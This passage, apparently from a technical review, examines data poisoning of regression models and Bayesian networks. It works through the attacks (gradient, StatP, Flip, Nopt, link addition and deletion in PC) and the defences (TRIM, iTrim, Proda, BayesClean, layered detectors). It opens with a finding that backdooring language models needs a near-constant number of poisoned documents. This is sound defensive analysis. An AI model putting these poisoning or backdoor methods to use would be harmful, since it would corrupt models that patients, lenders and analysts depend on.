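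On this view, more data should help in proportion if n stays the same. This doesn't seem to hold for language models when the attack plants a backdoor, a hidden response to a chosen trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly constant for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on more than 40 times as much text as the smallest.

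## Linear regression: loans, drug doses and house prices

Linear regression predicts a number, such as a drug dose or a house price, from a record's features. Someone who poisons a regression can set the response, the number the model learns to predict, to any value the analyst will accept. This makes the attacks considerably stronger than those on classifiers, where the attacker can only swap one label for another.

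### Least squares, ridge regression and leverage

For a record with features x, the model predicts w·x + b, where w holds one weight per feature. The residual is the true response minus the prediction. Ordinary least squares picks the w and b that minimise the sum of the squared residuals. With one feature and a line that has to pass through the origin, this gives

slope = Σxy / Σx²

The points (1,1), (2,2), (3,3) and (4,4) give a slope of 30/30, or 1. A false record at (10,0) adds nothing to the numerator and 100 to the denominator, so the slope drops to 30/130, or 0.23.

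Adding a record (x, y) to data with slope b changes the slope by x(y − bx)/(Σx² + x²), where the sum covers the genuine records. The damage depends on both x and how far the record lies from the line. If the analyst rejected any x above 4, the attacker would need seven records at (4,0) to pull the slope down as far as the single record at (10,0) does.

Statisticians measure this second ingredient as leverage. For a line through the origin, a record's leverage is its x² divided by the sum of x² over all records, so the false record has a leverage of 100/130, or 0.77, and (4,4) has 16/130, or 0.12. With many features the formula is h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x, where x is the record's feature vector and X is the table of features with one row per record. If a record's response rises by one, its fitted value rises by h.

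High leverage also makes a false record harder to detect from its residual, which equals (1 − h) times the record's distance from the line fitted to the other records. The clean line predicts 10 at x = 10, and the false record lies 10 away from it, but once the record is included in the fit, its residual is only 2.3. The genuine record (4,4) now has a residual of 3.1, so an analyst who looks for the largest residual will suspect it instead of the false one.

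Ridge regression adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights. In the example, the slope becomes Σxy/(Σx² + λ). With λ = 10, the clean slope is 0.75 and the poisoned slope is 0.21. The penalty gives no real protection here because it pulls the slope towards zero, where this attacker wants it. LASSO instead penalizes the absolute values of the weights and sets some to exactly zero. Elastic net combines the two penalties.

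### The gradient attack and the statistical attack

In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) were the first to systematically study the poisoning of linear regression models. They scaled every feature and response to between 0 and 1, and let the attacker add false records with any values in that range.

Their stronger attack uses the two-level problem and the gradient climb that Biggio and colleagues used on support vector machines. The attacker copies some training records at random and replaces each response y with 1 − y, or with 1 − y rounded to 0 or 1. The climb then moves the false records one at a time and ends when a full pass over them barely increases the error.

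Earlier attacks of this kind changed only the features. Jagielski and colleagues also changed the response, and they tried measuring the damage on a separate validation sample instead of the training data. Both choices strengthened the attack. For LASSO on house prices with 20% poison, a version adapted from attacks on classifiers raised the mean squared error to 0.054, and the improved version raised it to 0.369. At that level, predictions typically miss by about 0.6 on a response scale of 0 to 1.

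For ordinary least squares, they found that the direction in which a false response should move depends on the difference between the poisoned and original predictions at that record. If poisoning has already raised the line there, the response should increase until it reaches the limit of the allowed range. They concluded that the most effective false records lie near the corners of the feature space.

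The statistical attack, StatP, places false records directly at the corners of the feature space. The attacker estimates the mean and covariance of the training data, draws records from a normal distribution with those values, and rounds every feature to 0 or 1. The attacker then gets the model's prediction for each record and sets the response to the opposite end of the range. The attacker must be able to query the model but does not need to know the fitting method. StatP took about a tenth of a second on the house prices, while the gradient attack took 337 seconds for ridge regression and 408 for LASSO. The gradient attack usually did more damage, but StatP roughly matched it for ridge regression on two of the three datasets and beat it by 11% in one case.

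The three datasets covered warfarin doses (5,700 patients), interest rates on loans from the Lending Club website (887,383 loans) and house sale prices (1,460 houses). Jagielski and colleagues took 1,400 records from each and used a third of them for training. They varied the poisoned share of the training set from 4% to 20%. In the worst case the mean squared error was 155.7 times that of the clean model.

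That multiple can be misleading, because a model with a tiny error before poisoning can show a huge ratio after moderate damage. A straight line fitted the loan data poorly even before poisoning, and no attack did nearly as well on that data. For LASSO at a 20% poisoning rate, the best gradient attack reached an error of 0.038. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that false records have less effect when the genuine ones are already widely scattered.

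Leverage probably contributes too. The leverages in a least-squares fit add up to at most the number of fitted parameters. After encoding, the house data had 275 features and about 467 training records, so the average leverage could be as high as 0.59. For the loan data, with 89 features, it could be at most 0.19. When a regression has nearly as many features as records, each record, genuine or false, strongly influences its own prediction.

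When the attacker had to design the attack on similar data instead of the training data, the resulting error was mostly 0.89 to 1.30 times that of the original attack. The exception was the gradient attack on house prices, where the ratio was 0.48 for ridge regression and 1.78 for LASSO.

### What happens to the warfarin doses

Warfarin is a blood thinner with a narrow safe range. Too much causes bleeding and too little allows clots. Jagielski and colleagues compared the doses predicted before and after the gradient attack with 20% poison:

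| Share of patients | Dose changed by at least (ridge) | Dose changed by at least (LASSO) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 32% | 37% |
| 75% | 88% | 93% |
| 50% | 151% | 139% |
| 25% | 274% | 224% |
| 10% | 460% | 359% |

The paper's text calls some of these figures averages, but its table lists them as quantiles. With 8% poison, half the patients still had their dose changed by about 75% or more.

Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, added 2% poison to the warfarin data, a more realistic amount for one attacker to control than a fifth of the dataset. The data came from 59 contributors, who supplied 1.7% each on average. The paper's attack, Flip, uses neither the training data nor the model. The attacker takes records that are similar to the training data and have responses near one end of the allowed range, then moves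 each response to the other end without changing the features.

The typical model's mean absolute error rose from 8.49 to 11.07, and about 21% fewer patients had a predicted dose within 20% of the correct one. So one average-sized contributor could do noticeable harm, though far less than the 20% attack. Across 26 datasets, a 4% poisoning rate doubled the mean squared error of most of the models.

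Flip also worked on non-linear models, where StatP mostly failed. At a 10% poisoning rate, StatP raised a neural network's error only from 0.051 to 0.055. A flexible model can fit false records in a region with no genuine ones without changing its predictions much elsewhere. Flip puts its false responses where genuine records are, so fitting them pulls the model's predictions away from the genuine responses.

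### How close an attack comes to the worst possible

Gradient ascent may stop at a local peak, so the damage it does is only a lower limit on what an attacker could do. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (Sato, Aumüller and Matsui, 2026) identifies the worst case for one special kind of regression, which some databases use to predict a key's position in sorted order from its value. Searches take longer when the fitted line is less accurate.

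The attacker can insert unused whole numbers between the smallest and largest keys. The attacker controls only the feature, because the response is the key's rank, but each inserted key also raises the rank of every larger key by one. Sato and colleagues proved that, as an inserted key moves across the gap between two genuine keys, the fitted line's error either changes in one direction or falls and then rises. The error is therefore largest at an end of the gap, next to a genuine key, so the attacker can find the best single insertion by checking at most two places per genuine key.

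When an attacker inserts several keys, choosing the best one at each step does not always do the most damage. For the keys 2, 11, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39, the mean squared error is 0.13. The best single insertion, 12, raises it to 0.30, and the best next one, 10, raises it to 0.56. Inserting 37 and 38 instead raises it to 0.60. Sato and colleagues also derived an upper bound on the damage from any attack of a given size, which an analyst can use as a guarantee. In 3,000 test cases, the bound was at most 1.25 times the error from the one-at-a-time attack, and 1.03 times on average.

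No comparable result covers regressions with dozens of features, where researchers have mainly made the attacks more realistic or better optimised. A gradient attack treats a yes-or-no column as a continuous number, so it may produce a house that is 0.4 in one district, which a simple validity check would catch. *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (2025) avoids this by letting the attacker choose real categories along with the numerical values. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) addresses the problem of local peaks in logistic regression, a related model that predicts probabilities. It recasts the two-level problem as a single-level one and searches for its global solution.

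### TRIM and its guarantee

Jagielski and colleagues also proposed a defence, TRIM. Suppose the data hold n genuine records and p false ones, and the analyst knows both numbers but not which records are which. TRIM then works as follows:

1. Pick n records at random and fit the model to them.
2. Compute the residual of every record, including the ones left out, and keep the n records with the smallest residuals.
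3. Refit the model to those n records.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops falling.

Neither choosing the records with the smallest residuals nor refitting the model can raise the loss, and there are only finitely many sets of n records, so the procedure must stop. In the experiments it took at most a few dozen rounds.

The guarantee concerns the best possible outcome of such trimming. Let θ̂ be the model with the lowest loss over every choice of n records, and let θ* be the model fitted to the genuine data D alone, with loss L(D, θ*). Jagielski and colleagues proved that there is a set D′ of n − p genuine records for which

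MSE(D′, θ̂) ≤ L(D, θ*) / (1 − p/n)

The n genuine records are one of the available choices, so the best choice has a loss no higher than theirs. At most p of the records in the best choice are false, so at least n − p are genuine. The squared errors of those n − p records add up to no more than the total for all n, and dividing that total by n − p instead of n gives the bound. With one false record for every five genuine ones, the error on D′ is at most 1.25 times the clean loss.

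The bound holds however the attacker chooses the false records, and it needs no assumption about how the data arose. But it leaves out p of the genuine records, which the model may fit badly. If those records belong to patients with an unusual gene variant, the bound doesn't limit the errors in their predicted doses. It also applies to the global optimum θ̂, while TRIM finds only a local one, and no known efficient method always finds the global one.

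### Where TRIM starts decides where it ends

The five points from the beginning of this section show how much that last condition matters. Suppose TRIM starts from the line fitted to all five, with a slope of 0.23, and keeps four records. The genuine records have residuals of 0.8, 1.5, 2.3 and 3.1, and the false record's residual is 2.3 in size. TRIM drops (4,4), keeps the false record and refits, and the slope falls to 14/114, or 0.12. On this line (4,4) still has the largest residual, at 3.5, so TRIM stops there, with a worse slope than the analyst would have had with no defence.

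If TRIM starts from the four clean points, it fits a line with slope 1 that passes through all four and is off by 10 at the false record. TRIM therefore keeps the clean points and stays at slope 1 with zero loss. This is the global optimum, and the guarantee applies to it.

TRIM as published starts from a random set of n records. Five sets of four are possible here, and all four that include the false record lead to the slope of 0.12. An analyst could run TRIM several times and keep the answer with the lowest loss, which would work for five points. With 100 genuine records and five false ones, only about one random start in 97 million would contain no false records. TRIM can also work from a start that includes false records if the line fitted to it leaves larger errors on the false records than on the genuine ones, but a false record with high leverage makes such starts harder to find.

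A loss that grows more slowly than the square doesn't solve the problem either, because it limits the effect of a large residual but not of a large x. Suppose the analyst minimises the sum of the absolute residuals, which is what Huber's loss approaches as its squared part shrinks, and the false record is at (11,0). For any slope b between 0 and 1, the absolute residuals of the genuine records add up to 10(1 − b) and that of the false record is 11b. The total is 10 + b, which is smallest at b = 0. Least squares would have given a slope of 0.20, so the method meant to be more robust does worse.

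Differences in leverage may explain why Huber regression did well in one study and badly in another. In Müller and colleagues' warfarin test, its error rose only from 8.40 to 8.46. In Jagielski and colleagues' tests, it made matters worse, with an error on the house prices 3.28 times that of undefended ridge regression. Flip leaves the features at genuine values, so its records have ordinary leverage and conspicuous responses, which Huber's loss handles well. The attacks of Jagielski and colleagues can push the features to the extremes of their range. Jagielski and colleagues instead attribute Huber's poor results to the false records resembling genuine ones, which is a little hard to reconcile with features rounded to 0 or 1.

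In those experiments, TRIM kept the error for ridge regression and LASSO to at most 1% above the clean model's, and it ran in about 0.02 seconds on the house data. RANSAC, an older method that fits models to random subsets and looks for one with few outliers, left an error 4.66 times the clean model's in the house-price test where Huber regression failed. RONI, the spam filter's defence, made the error 18% worse than no defence. But the gradient attack targeted an undefended regression, and the tests did not include an attacker who knew about TRIM and tried to get past it.

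TRIM was also given the correct number of false records. Müller and colleagues showed that if the analyst has to guess this number and guesses too low, some poison stays in the data. If the guess is too high, TRIM discards genuine records, usually the most informative ones about unusual cases, and the test error rises again. Cross-validation cannot determine the right number because the validation records may be poisoned too.

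Their solution, iTrim, runs TRIM with increasing guesses of how many records are false. The training loss falls steeply while false records remain and then levels off, so iTrim picks the first guess at which the loss no longer falls by more than a small threshold. In the warfarin test, this reduced the typical error from 11.07 to 8.51, almost exactly its value without poisoning. But iTrim relies on false records having much larger residuals than genuine ones, so an attacker who avoids large residuals would presumably make it harder to detect where the loss levels off.

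### Nopt and Proda

*With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) responded with a new attack, Nopt, and a new defence, Proda. Nopt still uses gradient ascent, but it maximises the error on genuine and false records together, whereas the earlier attack used only genuine records. At 20% poison, the paper reports that Nopt caused a higher error than the earlier attack for all 16 combinations of four models and four datasets. The error was about four times as high on a bike-sharing dataset, but it rose only from 0.134 to 0.145 on the warfarin data with ridge regression.

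It is doubtful how much of this is real damage. Adding two false records at (1,11) and (1,−9) to the four clean points leaves the slope at exactly 1 and changes no prediction, yet it raises the sum of squared residuals over all the records from 0 to 200. Nopt's objective rewards that kind of scatter. Wen and colleagues attribute its advantage to the error on the training data, so the comparison may partly measure what Nopt was built to maximise. The same 24 error figures also appear twice, once as results for three different models at 20% poison and once as results for LASSO at three different poisoning rates, so at least one of the tables is mislabelled.

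Proda is the more useful idea because it improves on TRIM's starting point, a random set of n records that almost certainly includes poisoned ones. A much smaller group may well contain none. The analyst draws many groups of γ records, fits a line to each, finds the n records closest to each line, refits to those, and keeps the fit with the smallest error. In the five-point example, groups of one record are enough. Starting from any genuine point gives a slope of 1 and a mean squared error of zero, while starting from the false point gives the slope of 0.12 and an error of 3.1, so Proda picks the right line.

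If a share ε of the records is false, a group of γ records is clean with probability (1 − ε)^γ. To make the chance of having no clean group less than 1 in 100,000, the analyst needs

β = log(0.00001) / log(1 − (1 − ε)^γ)

groups. With 20% poison, groups of six require 38 draws and groups of 50 require about 807,000.

Wen and colleagues stress that TRIM could in theory take exponentially many rounds, while Proda has a fixed limit. But each group Proda draws must have at least one more record than there are features, and the number of groups it must draw grows exponentially with group size. The house data have 275 features, so Proda would need more than 10²⁷ groups. Wen and colleagues tested the defence on only the first three to eight features of each dataset, citing computational limits. TRIM was also faster on average, taking 0.02 seconds by their estimate, compared with 807 seconds for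 Proda with groups of 50.

Wen and colleagues measured success by the error on the records that each defence kept. Discarding the worst-fitting records lowers the error on the rest whether or not the model has improved, which is why Proda often appears to beat clean data. On the house prices, its error was 0.005 with 20% poison, against 0.03 for the clean model. A wrong guess about the amount of poison still increased the error, which was 0.075 when the analyst assumed 10% and the true figure was 20%. Wen and colleagues recommend assuming 20%, on the grounds that attackers rarely control more.

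### Trading damage for stealth

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues reject that ceiling because, as noted earlier, an intruder may be able to take over many identical sensors cheaply. They also drop the assumption that the attacker wants as much damage as possible. Their attacker maximises

α × (error on validation data) − (1 − α) × R

where R is the risk of detection and α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. At α = 1 the attacker cares only about damage, and at α = 0.1 almost only about stealth.

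Carnerero-Cano and colleagues define R by drawing two lines parallel to the clean one, a typical residual σ above it and σ below it, and multiplying the losses measured from each. For one false record with residual r, this product is proportional to (r² − σ²)². It is zero when the record is one typical residual away from the clean line. At two typical residuals it is nine times its value on the line, and at three it is 64 times that value. The attacker therefore has a reason to put records off the line, but where an ordinary genuine record might be. If R were simply the distance from the clean line, the safest false records would lie on the line and do no harm.

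The two parts of the objective can differ greatly in size. Without a correction, the false records moved abruptly from far outliers at α = 1 to unremarkable positions at α = 0.6. Dividing each part by a reference value made the change gradual.

They tested this on loans, heart disease, Boston house prices and the energy use of household appliances, with training sets of 253 to 9,868 records. The poisoning rate ranged from 0 to 45%. They describe the attack as injection, but in the experiments the false records replaced genuine ones, which makes each false record more harmful.

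They compared an undefended model with models defended by TRIM, Huber regression and SEVER, which scores records by how strongly they influence the fit. All three defences could do worse than no defence. Even against attackers who did not try to avoid detection, some defences helped only when the poisoning rate was below about 15%. Against the stealthiest attacks, most of them increased the error, and Huber regression did poorly on every dataset except the appliances one. The same pattern appeared with a small neural network.

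This is partly due to the set-up. TRIM and SEVER require the user to set the fraction of records to reject, and the researchers set it to 40% throughout because they were testing attacks of up to 45%. At low levels of poison, both methods therefore discarded many genuine records. A very stealthy attack also leaves little damage to repair. If 20% of the records lie one typical residual (σ) above the line and have the same spread of features as the rest, they lift the line by 0.2σ and raise the mean squared error by 4%. An attacker can do more damage by tilting the line, but a defence that discards 40% of the data can easily add more error than it removes.

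A synthetic example removes the first of these complications. The genuine records scatter around the line y = 0.8x, and the analyst tells TRIM the exact number of false ones. TRIM filters them out when they make up 20% of the data, but at around 24% it starts to miss some. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues think that by then the false records have pulled the line so far that the genuine records have errors at least as large as the false ones do. The same thing happens to (4,4) in the five-point example, where one high-leverage record pulls the line instead of many ordinary-looking ones.

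### BayesClean

Their own defence, BayesClean, fits a Bayesian linear regression and judges each record by the uncertainty of its prediction. The model starts with a bell-curve prior on the weights and learns the noise level from the data. For a record with features x, the variance of the prediction is

σ*² = (noise variance) + xᵀΣx

where Σ is the covariance of the weights under the posterior. If the noise variance were fixed, adding records would only shrink the total. Because the model learns it from the data, false records that fit badly push it up, and the accepted band around the line widens as the poison increases. This makes the defence less likely to discard genuine records just because the line has moved away from them.

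BayesClean accepts records within c₁ standard deviations of the prediction, flags those between c₁ and c₂ for inspection, and rejects the rest. The analyst doesn't have to guess the number of false records or have a trusted dataset. In the synthetic example, it still filtered out the false records at 30% poisoning. On the real datasets, it beat most of the other defences once poisoning exceeded 20% to 30%, including when the attackers were stealthy.

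Below that level, which most attackers would struggle to exceed, BayesClean performed about as well as its rivals. DUTI, which uses a small set of trusted records, also performed well on three of the four datasets, so an analyst who can verify some records by hand may not need BayesClean. Every defence was less effective when the model was a neural network, and in some cases BayesClean did worse than no defence.

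The cut-offs are also strict. In the experiments, c₁ was 0.5 and the researchers rejected the flagged records along with the others. If residuals follow a bell curve, about 62% of genuine records lie more than half a standard deviation from the line, so the rule would discard most of a clean dataset. The choice of c₁ in effect determines how much to reject, even if one value served for all four datasets.

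BayesClean remains weak against high-leverage records. With a nearly flat prior, the term xᵀΣx is the noise variance multiplied by the record's leverage, so BayesClean tolerates larger deviations in the records that can do the most harm. In the five-point example, the false record lies 0.7 standard deviations from its prediction, while the genuine records (3,3) and (4,4) lie 0.9 and 1.2 from theirs. A cut-off of 1 would reject only (4,4), as TRIM does. A cut-off of 0.5 would keep only (1,1), which happens to give the right slope.

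BayesClean also has no certificate, and the attackers in its tests did not know about it. An attacker who did could perhaps add a few extreme records to widen the band and then place the rest inside it. The researchers also scaled each dataset using the mean and standard deviation of the clean records, which a real analyst would not have, and they leave attacks on that step to future work.

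## Bayesian networks: adding and removing links

Poisoning a regression changes the size of its coefficients, while poisoning a Bayesian network can also change which variables are directly linked. Analysts often use a significance test to decide whether each link is present. To add or remove a link, the attacker then has to push the test statistic across a threshold, which can take only a few records.

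### What the links mean

A Bayesian network has an arrow from one variable to another when the second depends directly on the first. The arrows never form a loop. The variables with arrows into x are its parents, and the network holds a table with the probability of each value of x for every combination of its parents' values. Multiplying the relevant entries gives the probability of a complete record:

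P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

The usual test case for attacks is the Chest Clinic network, which Steffen Lauritzen and David Spiegelhalter published in 1988. It describes an imaginary patient with eight yes-or-no variables:

| Letter | Variable | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| A | Recent visit to Asia | none |
| S | Smoking | none |
| T | Tuberculosis | A |
| L | Lung cancer | S |
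| B | Bronchitis | S |
| E | Either tuberculosis or lung cancer | T, L |
| X | Abnormal chest X-ray | E |
| D | Dyspnoea (shortness of breath) | E, B |

These tables need 18 probabilities. Without the network, the analyst would need 255, one for every combination of values but the last.

The saving comes from the missing arrows, which stand for conditional independence. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one gives no further information about the other. For example, smokers have more abnormal X-rays than non-smokers, but if a doctor already knows whether a patient has one of the two diseases, knowing whether the patient smokes doesn't help predict the X-ray result.

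When two arrows meet at the same node, as in T → E ← L, the pattern reverses. Tuberculosis and lung cancer are independent in the whole population but dependent among patients known to have at least one of the two, because a patient in that group without tuberculosis must have lung cancer. This arrangement is called a v-structure if no link joins the two parents.

Data alone can't settle the direction of every arrow. S → L → E and S ← L ← E imply the same independences, so no number of records can distinguish them. Two networks that imply the same independences are called Markov equivalent, which happens exactly when they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same v-structures. Adding or deleting a link therefore always produces a network that implies different independences.

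### How the PC algorithm finds links

The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, learns the links from data. Li, Cabeli and colleagues (2019), in *Constraint-based Causal Structure Learning with Consistent Separating Sets*, describe the first step that all methods of this family share: start with every pair of variables linked and delete a link whenever some test finds the pair independent. In full, PC works as follows:

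1. Link every pair of variables.
2. Test each linked pair for independence, first on its own, then within groups that share the value of one neighbouring variable, then two, and so on. If any test fails to find dependence, delete the link and note which variables defined the groups.
3. For each chain P–Q–R in which P and R have no link, check whether Q was among the variables that separated them. If it wasn't, point both arrows at Q, which makes a v-structure.
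4. Direct any other link whose opposite direction would create a new v-structure or a loop.

Some versions then direct the remaining links at random.

For yes-or-no variables, the usual test is the chi-square test. The analyst counts the records in each of the four combinations of two variables and works out how many independence would predict, which is the row total times the column total divided by the number of records. The statistic is the sum over the four cells of

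(observed − expected)² / expected

At the usual 5% significance level, the analyst declares the variables dependent if the statistic exceeds 3.84. When the variables are independent, the statistic still exceeds this threshold by chance about one time in twenty.

Deleting a link should be easier than adding one, because the attacker has to make only one of PC's tests miss the dependence, whereas adding a link requires all of them to detect one. But a false link can do more damage, because it also affects the directions of the arrows. If PC added a link between T and L, T–E–L would no longer qualify as a v-structure, and PC would have no basis for pointing those two arrows at E.

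### Five records that make a link

Suppose that among 10,000 records, X holds in 100, Y holds in 500 and both hold in 5. This is exactly what independence predicts, so the statistic is zero. The attacker wants the analyst to see a link and can inject records of any one kind:

| Injected records | Number needed to pass 3.84 |
|---|---|
| X and Y both true | 5 |
| Only X true | 131 |
| Only Y true | 691 |
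| Neither true | about 13,200 |

The five records work because they double the count in a cell that should hold about five. They raise the statistic to 4.4, and nearly all of that comes from this one cell. Four records would leave it at 2.9. The 13,200 records of the most common kind hardly change the count in their own cell proportionally. They work only by lowering the number of joint cases that independence predicts.

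As a rough rule, the attacker needs about twice the square root of the number of records expected in the rarest cell. With ten times as much data in the same proportions, that cell holds 50 records and the attacker needs 15 false ones. The share of the data the attacker must control falls from 0.05% to 0.015%, because a significance test gets more sensitive with more data, including to false records. By contrast, a fixed share of false records shifts the clinic's average wait by the same amount however large the dataset is.

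The false link is weak, though. In the smaller dataset, the five records raise the frequency of Y among records with X from 5% to 9.5%. In the larger one, the 15 records raise it only to 6.4%. An analyst could remove the attacker's advantage in large datasets by ignoring links below some minimum strength, however significant, but would then also miss real links that are weak.

### Attacks on the Chest Clinic network

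In 2018, Emad Alsuwat and colleagues tried such attacks on the PC algorithm. Koyuncu, Yener and colleagues (2023), in *Deception by Omission*, cite this work as the existing research on poisoning causal discovery by adding records. Alsuwat and colleagues simulated 10,000 patients from the Chest Clinic network and ran the version of PC in the commercial program Hugin at the 5% level. They then injected records in the cell where they would raise the statistic most. In a later paper, they repeated most of the attacks on 20,000 simulated patients:

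| Change to the learned network | False records, 10,000 patients | False records, 20,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Add A–E | 3 | 7 |
| Add T–L, which shields the v-structure at E | 8 | 4 |
| Add B–L | 13 | 7 |
| Add S–E | 40 | 21 |
| Add D–S | 74 | 67 |
| Delete A–T | 3 changed | 3 changed |

The choice of cell matters as much here as in the X and Y example. Adding the D–S link took 74 records if they were all of smokers with shortness of breath, 272 if they were of non-smokers with it, 1,120 if they were of smokers without it, and 1,701 if they were of non-smokers without it. The last two figures far exceed the 5% limit on poison that the researchers had set for their attacker.

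The A–T link is easy to delete because it depends on very few patients. In the standard version of the network, 1% of patients have visited Asia, and tuberculosis affects 5% of them and 1% of everyone else. A typical sample of 10,000 then has 100 visitors, five of them with tuberculosis, when about one would be expected if the two were independent. The chi-squared statistic is 15.4. If the attacker rewrites two of those five records so that the patient has neither visited Asia nor caught tuberculosis, it falls to 4.1, and a third rewrite lowers it to 1.1, so deleting the link should take three rewrites in an average sample.

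The other numbers are less reliable. By the square-root rule, doubling the data should raise them all by about 40%, but most of them fell. Each column comes from a single simulated dataset, and how close each statistic is to the threshold before the attack depends on chance. A figure like 3 or 8 could easily have been several times larger or smaller in another sample.

Even the network that PC learned from the 10,000 clean records was not Markov equivalent to the true one, and it had arrows from shortness of breath to bronchitis and from bronchitis to smoking. Alsuwat and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it changed this learned network, which is easier than corrupting one that the data firmly support. They also found that using a few more records than necessary made the result erratic. Eight records were enough to add T–L, but 17 also changed the network in other ways.

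### Choosing a link to attack

To pick targets, the same researchers devised a measure of link strength. For each combination of values of two variables, they take the posterior for its probability, a beta distribution with parameters y + α and n − y + β. Here y is the number of records with that combination, n is the total number of records, and α and β describe the prior. A tall, narrow peak means the data give a precise estimate of the probability. They define the link's strength as the height of the lowest peak, reasoning that the model is based on the fewest cases there and an attacker needs the fewest to change it.

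The measure ranked A–T as the weakest link and B–L as the most believable one to add. But the reasoning holds only if n counts the records with the relevant value of the first variable. Five tuberculosis cases among 100 visitors then give a low peak of about 18. The paper instead defines n as the size of the whole dataset, 10,000, so the same five cases give a peak of about 1,750, and the rarest combinations look the most certain. The ranking also missed the link that took the fewest records to add, which was A–E with three, compared with 13 for B–L. An attacker with the data could directly compute how many records each test needs.

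Alsuwat and colleagues then combined two changes in a targeted attack. The attacker, who might be a tobacco company, wants a network in which smoking leads to shortness of breath but not to lung cancer. Changing 114 records deleted the link between smoking and lung cancer, and injecting 74 more linked smoking with shortness of breath, for a total of 188 records, just under 2% of the data. However, according to the paper, the new arrow ran the wrong way, from shortness of breath to smoking. Markov equivalent networks fit the data equally well, so an attacker who cares about the direction of an arrow also has to control the v-structures around it.

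### Poison spread over several batches

An analyst who updates the network as data arrive may not see it change until after the last false records have come in. In their later paper, Alsuwat and colleagues gave the analyst 12,000 trusted records and then four batches of 2,000, with the false records spread over the batches. The attacks needed no more false records than before. In three of them, including the deletion of A–T, the network changed when the fourth batch arrived, although that batch contained no false records.

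In the X and Y example, a batch of genuine records can complete the attack. After four false records, the statistic is 2.9 and the analyst sees no link. The next 2,000 genuine records should contain about one with both X and Y. If they happen to contain two, and are otherwise typical, the statistic reaches 3.87 and the link appears. An analyst who searches that batch for poison will find nothing, because the false records arrived earlier.

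### A detector with two layers

Alsuwat and colleagues proposed a detector for both kinds of attack. Its first layer adapts Reject on Negative Impact, the defence for the spam filter. The analyst learns one network from the trusted data and another from the trusted and new data together, and adds up the differences between them. A missing or extra link adds 8 to the total if the variable it points to has other parents and 4 if it doesn't. A reversed link adds 8 if the reversal creates a v-structure and 2 otherwise. If the total is above zero, a person checks the whole batch. The weights don't affect this decision, because any difference between the networks puts the total above zero.

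The second layer looks for false records in batches that leave the network unchanged. For a record with values v₁ to vₙ, it computes

conflict = log [ P(v₁) × … × P(vₙ) / P(v₁, …, vₙ) ]

where the probabilities come from the trusted network. If the conflict is positive, the values appear together less often than they would if they were independent, and the record goes for checking. The analyst adds the rest of the batch to the trusted data.

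The researchers report that the first layer caught the attacks that arrived all at once and the second caught the gradual ones. But honest data can set off both layers. In a network with only smoking and bronchitis, the standard probabilities are that half the patients smoke and that bronchitis affects 60% of smokers and 30% of non-smokers. Smokers without bronchitis and non-smokers with it, who together make up 35% of honest patients, all have a positive conflict. If nobody checked these patients' records, only smokers with bronchitis and non-smokers without it would be added to the trusted data, and the link between smoking and bronchitis would look far stronger than it is.

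The second layer can also miss the poison. If the trusted network has no link between X and Y, and no other variables, the conflict of every record is exactly zero, so all five false records from the earlier example pass. In a larger network, the attacker can fill in the other fields so that the record fits the model. For example, a false record might describe a smoker with lung cancer, bronchitis, an abnormal X-ray and shortness of breath, who has recently visited Asia. Its probability under the standard network is about 660 times the product of the separate probabilities, because the symptoms fit the disease so well. The conflict is therefore strongly negative and the record passes, although an attacker would use this kind of record to link A with E.

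A more basic problem is that the first layer treats any change new data make to the model as a possible attack. New data should change a model when the world has changed or the first sample was unrepresentative. Alsuwat and colleagues concede this and list telling real changes from false ones as future work.

Networks learned from real data also change for much smaller reasons. Hulse, Eisty and Menzies (2025), in *Shaky Structures*, ran PC and three other algorithms on 23 datasets about software projects. They compared the networks from different random 90% samples of the same data, from successive versions of a program, from similar projects and from slightly different settings. More than half the links changed in these comparisons. Longer code appeared to cause bugs in one version of a program, but the direction was reversed in another. Colombo and Maathuis (2014), in *Order-Independent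 Constraint-Based Causal Structure Learning*, showed that PC's output can depend even on the order in which variables are listed. The Chest Clinic network, with eight variables and 20,000 records, is about as stable a setting as the detector could have had. On data like those of Hulse and colleagues, the detector would probably send nearly every batch for checking.

### Watching for a drop in certainty

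Alzahrani, Alsuwat and Alsuwat (2024), in *Evaluating the Efficacy of Latent Variables in Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks*, tried to detect poisoned data from the counts rather than the finished network. They place a latent (unobserved) variable between two variables of interest. They calculate its value from the same beta distributions as the link-strength measure, with n as the total number of records so far. As honest batches arrive, the estimate for each combination becomes more precise and the peak of its distribution rises. If a peak falls, the analyst sets the batch aside.

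The paper tested attacks using 15 simulated batches of 2,000 Chest Clinic patients. The attacks added the link A–E, B–L or T–L, or deleted the link A–T. The detector flagged two batches in each test. The paper describes the false positive rate as low, but its text gives no figure.

For a rare combination with q cases among K records, the height of the peak is roughly K/√(2πq). The peak falls when q grows faster than K², so the detector responds to a sudden excess of a rare combination, which an attacker needs to add a link. It should be much worse at noticing a deleted link, because removing rare cases makes the peak rise. The published figures for the attack on A–T are hard to reconcile with this. At the two flagged points, 6 patients in 6,000 and 17 in 16,000 had both visited Asia and caught tuberculosis, about twice as many as the standard probabilities predict. An excess of such patients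 would strengthen the A–T link, which the attack was meant to delete.

Honest records would also set off alarms by chance. By the standard probabilities, 4,000 honest records contain about two patients with both A and T, and the next 2,000 contain about one more. If that batch contains three or more, which happens about 8% of the time, the peak falls, and the analyst is watching four combinations for every pair of variables. Alzahrani and colleagues leave slow attacks and very small ones to future work, although changing three records can be enough to delete A–T.

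### Withholding true records

All these detectors look for false records, but Koyuncu and colleagues' attacker passes on only genuine data, leaving some values blank. This evades both cryptographic signatures, which prove that a sensor produced a reading, and audits that compare records with their originals. Analysts are used to gaps and tend to assume they are harmless.

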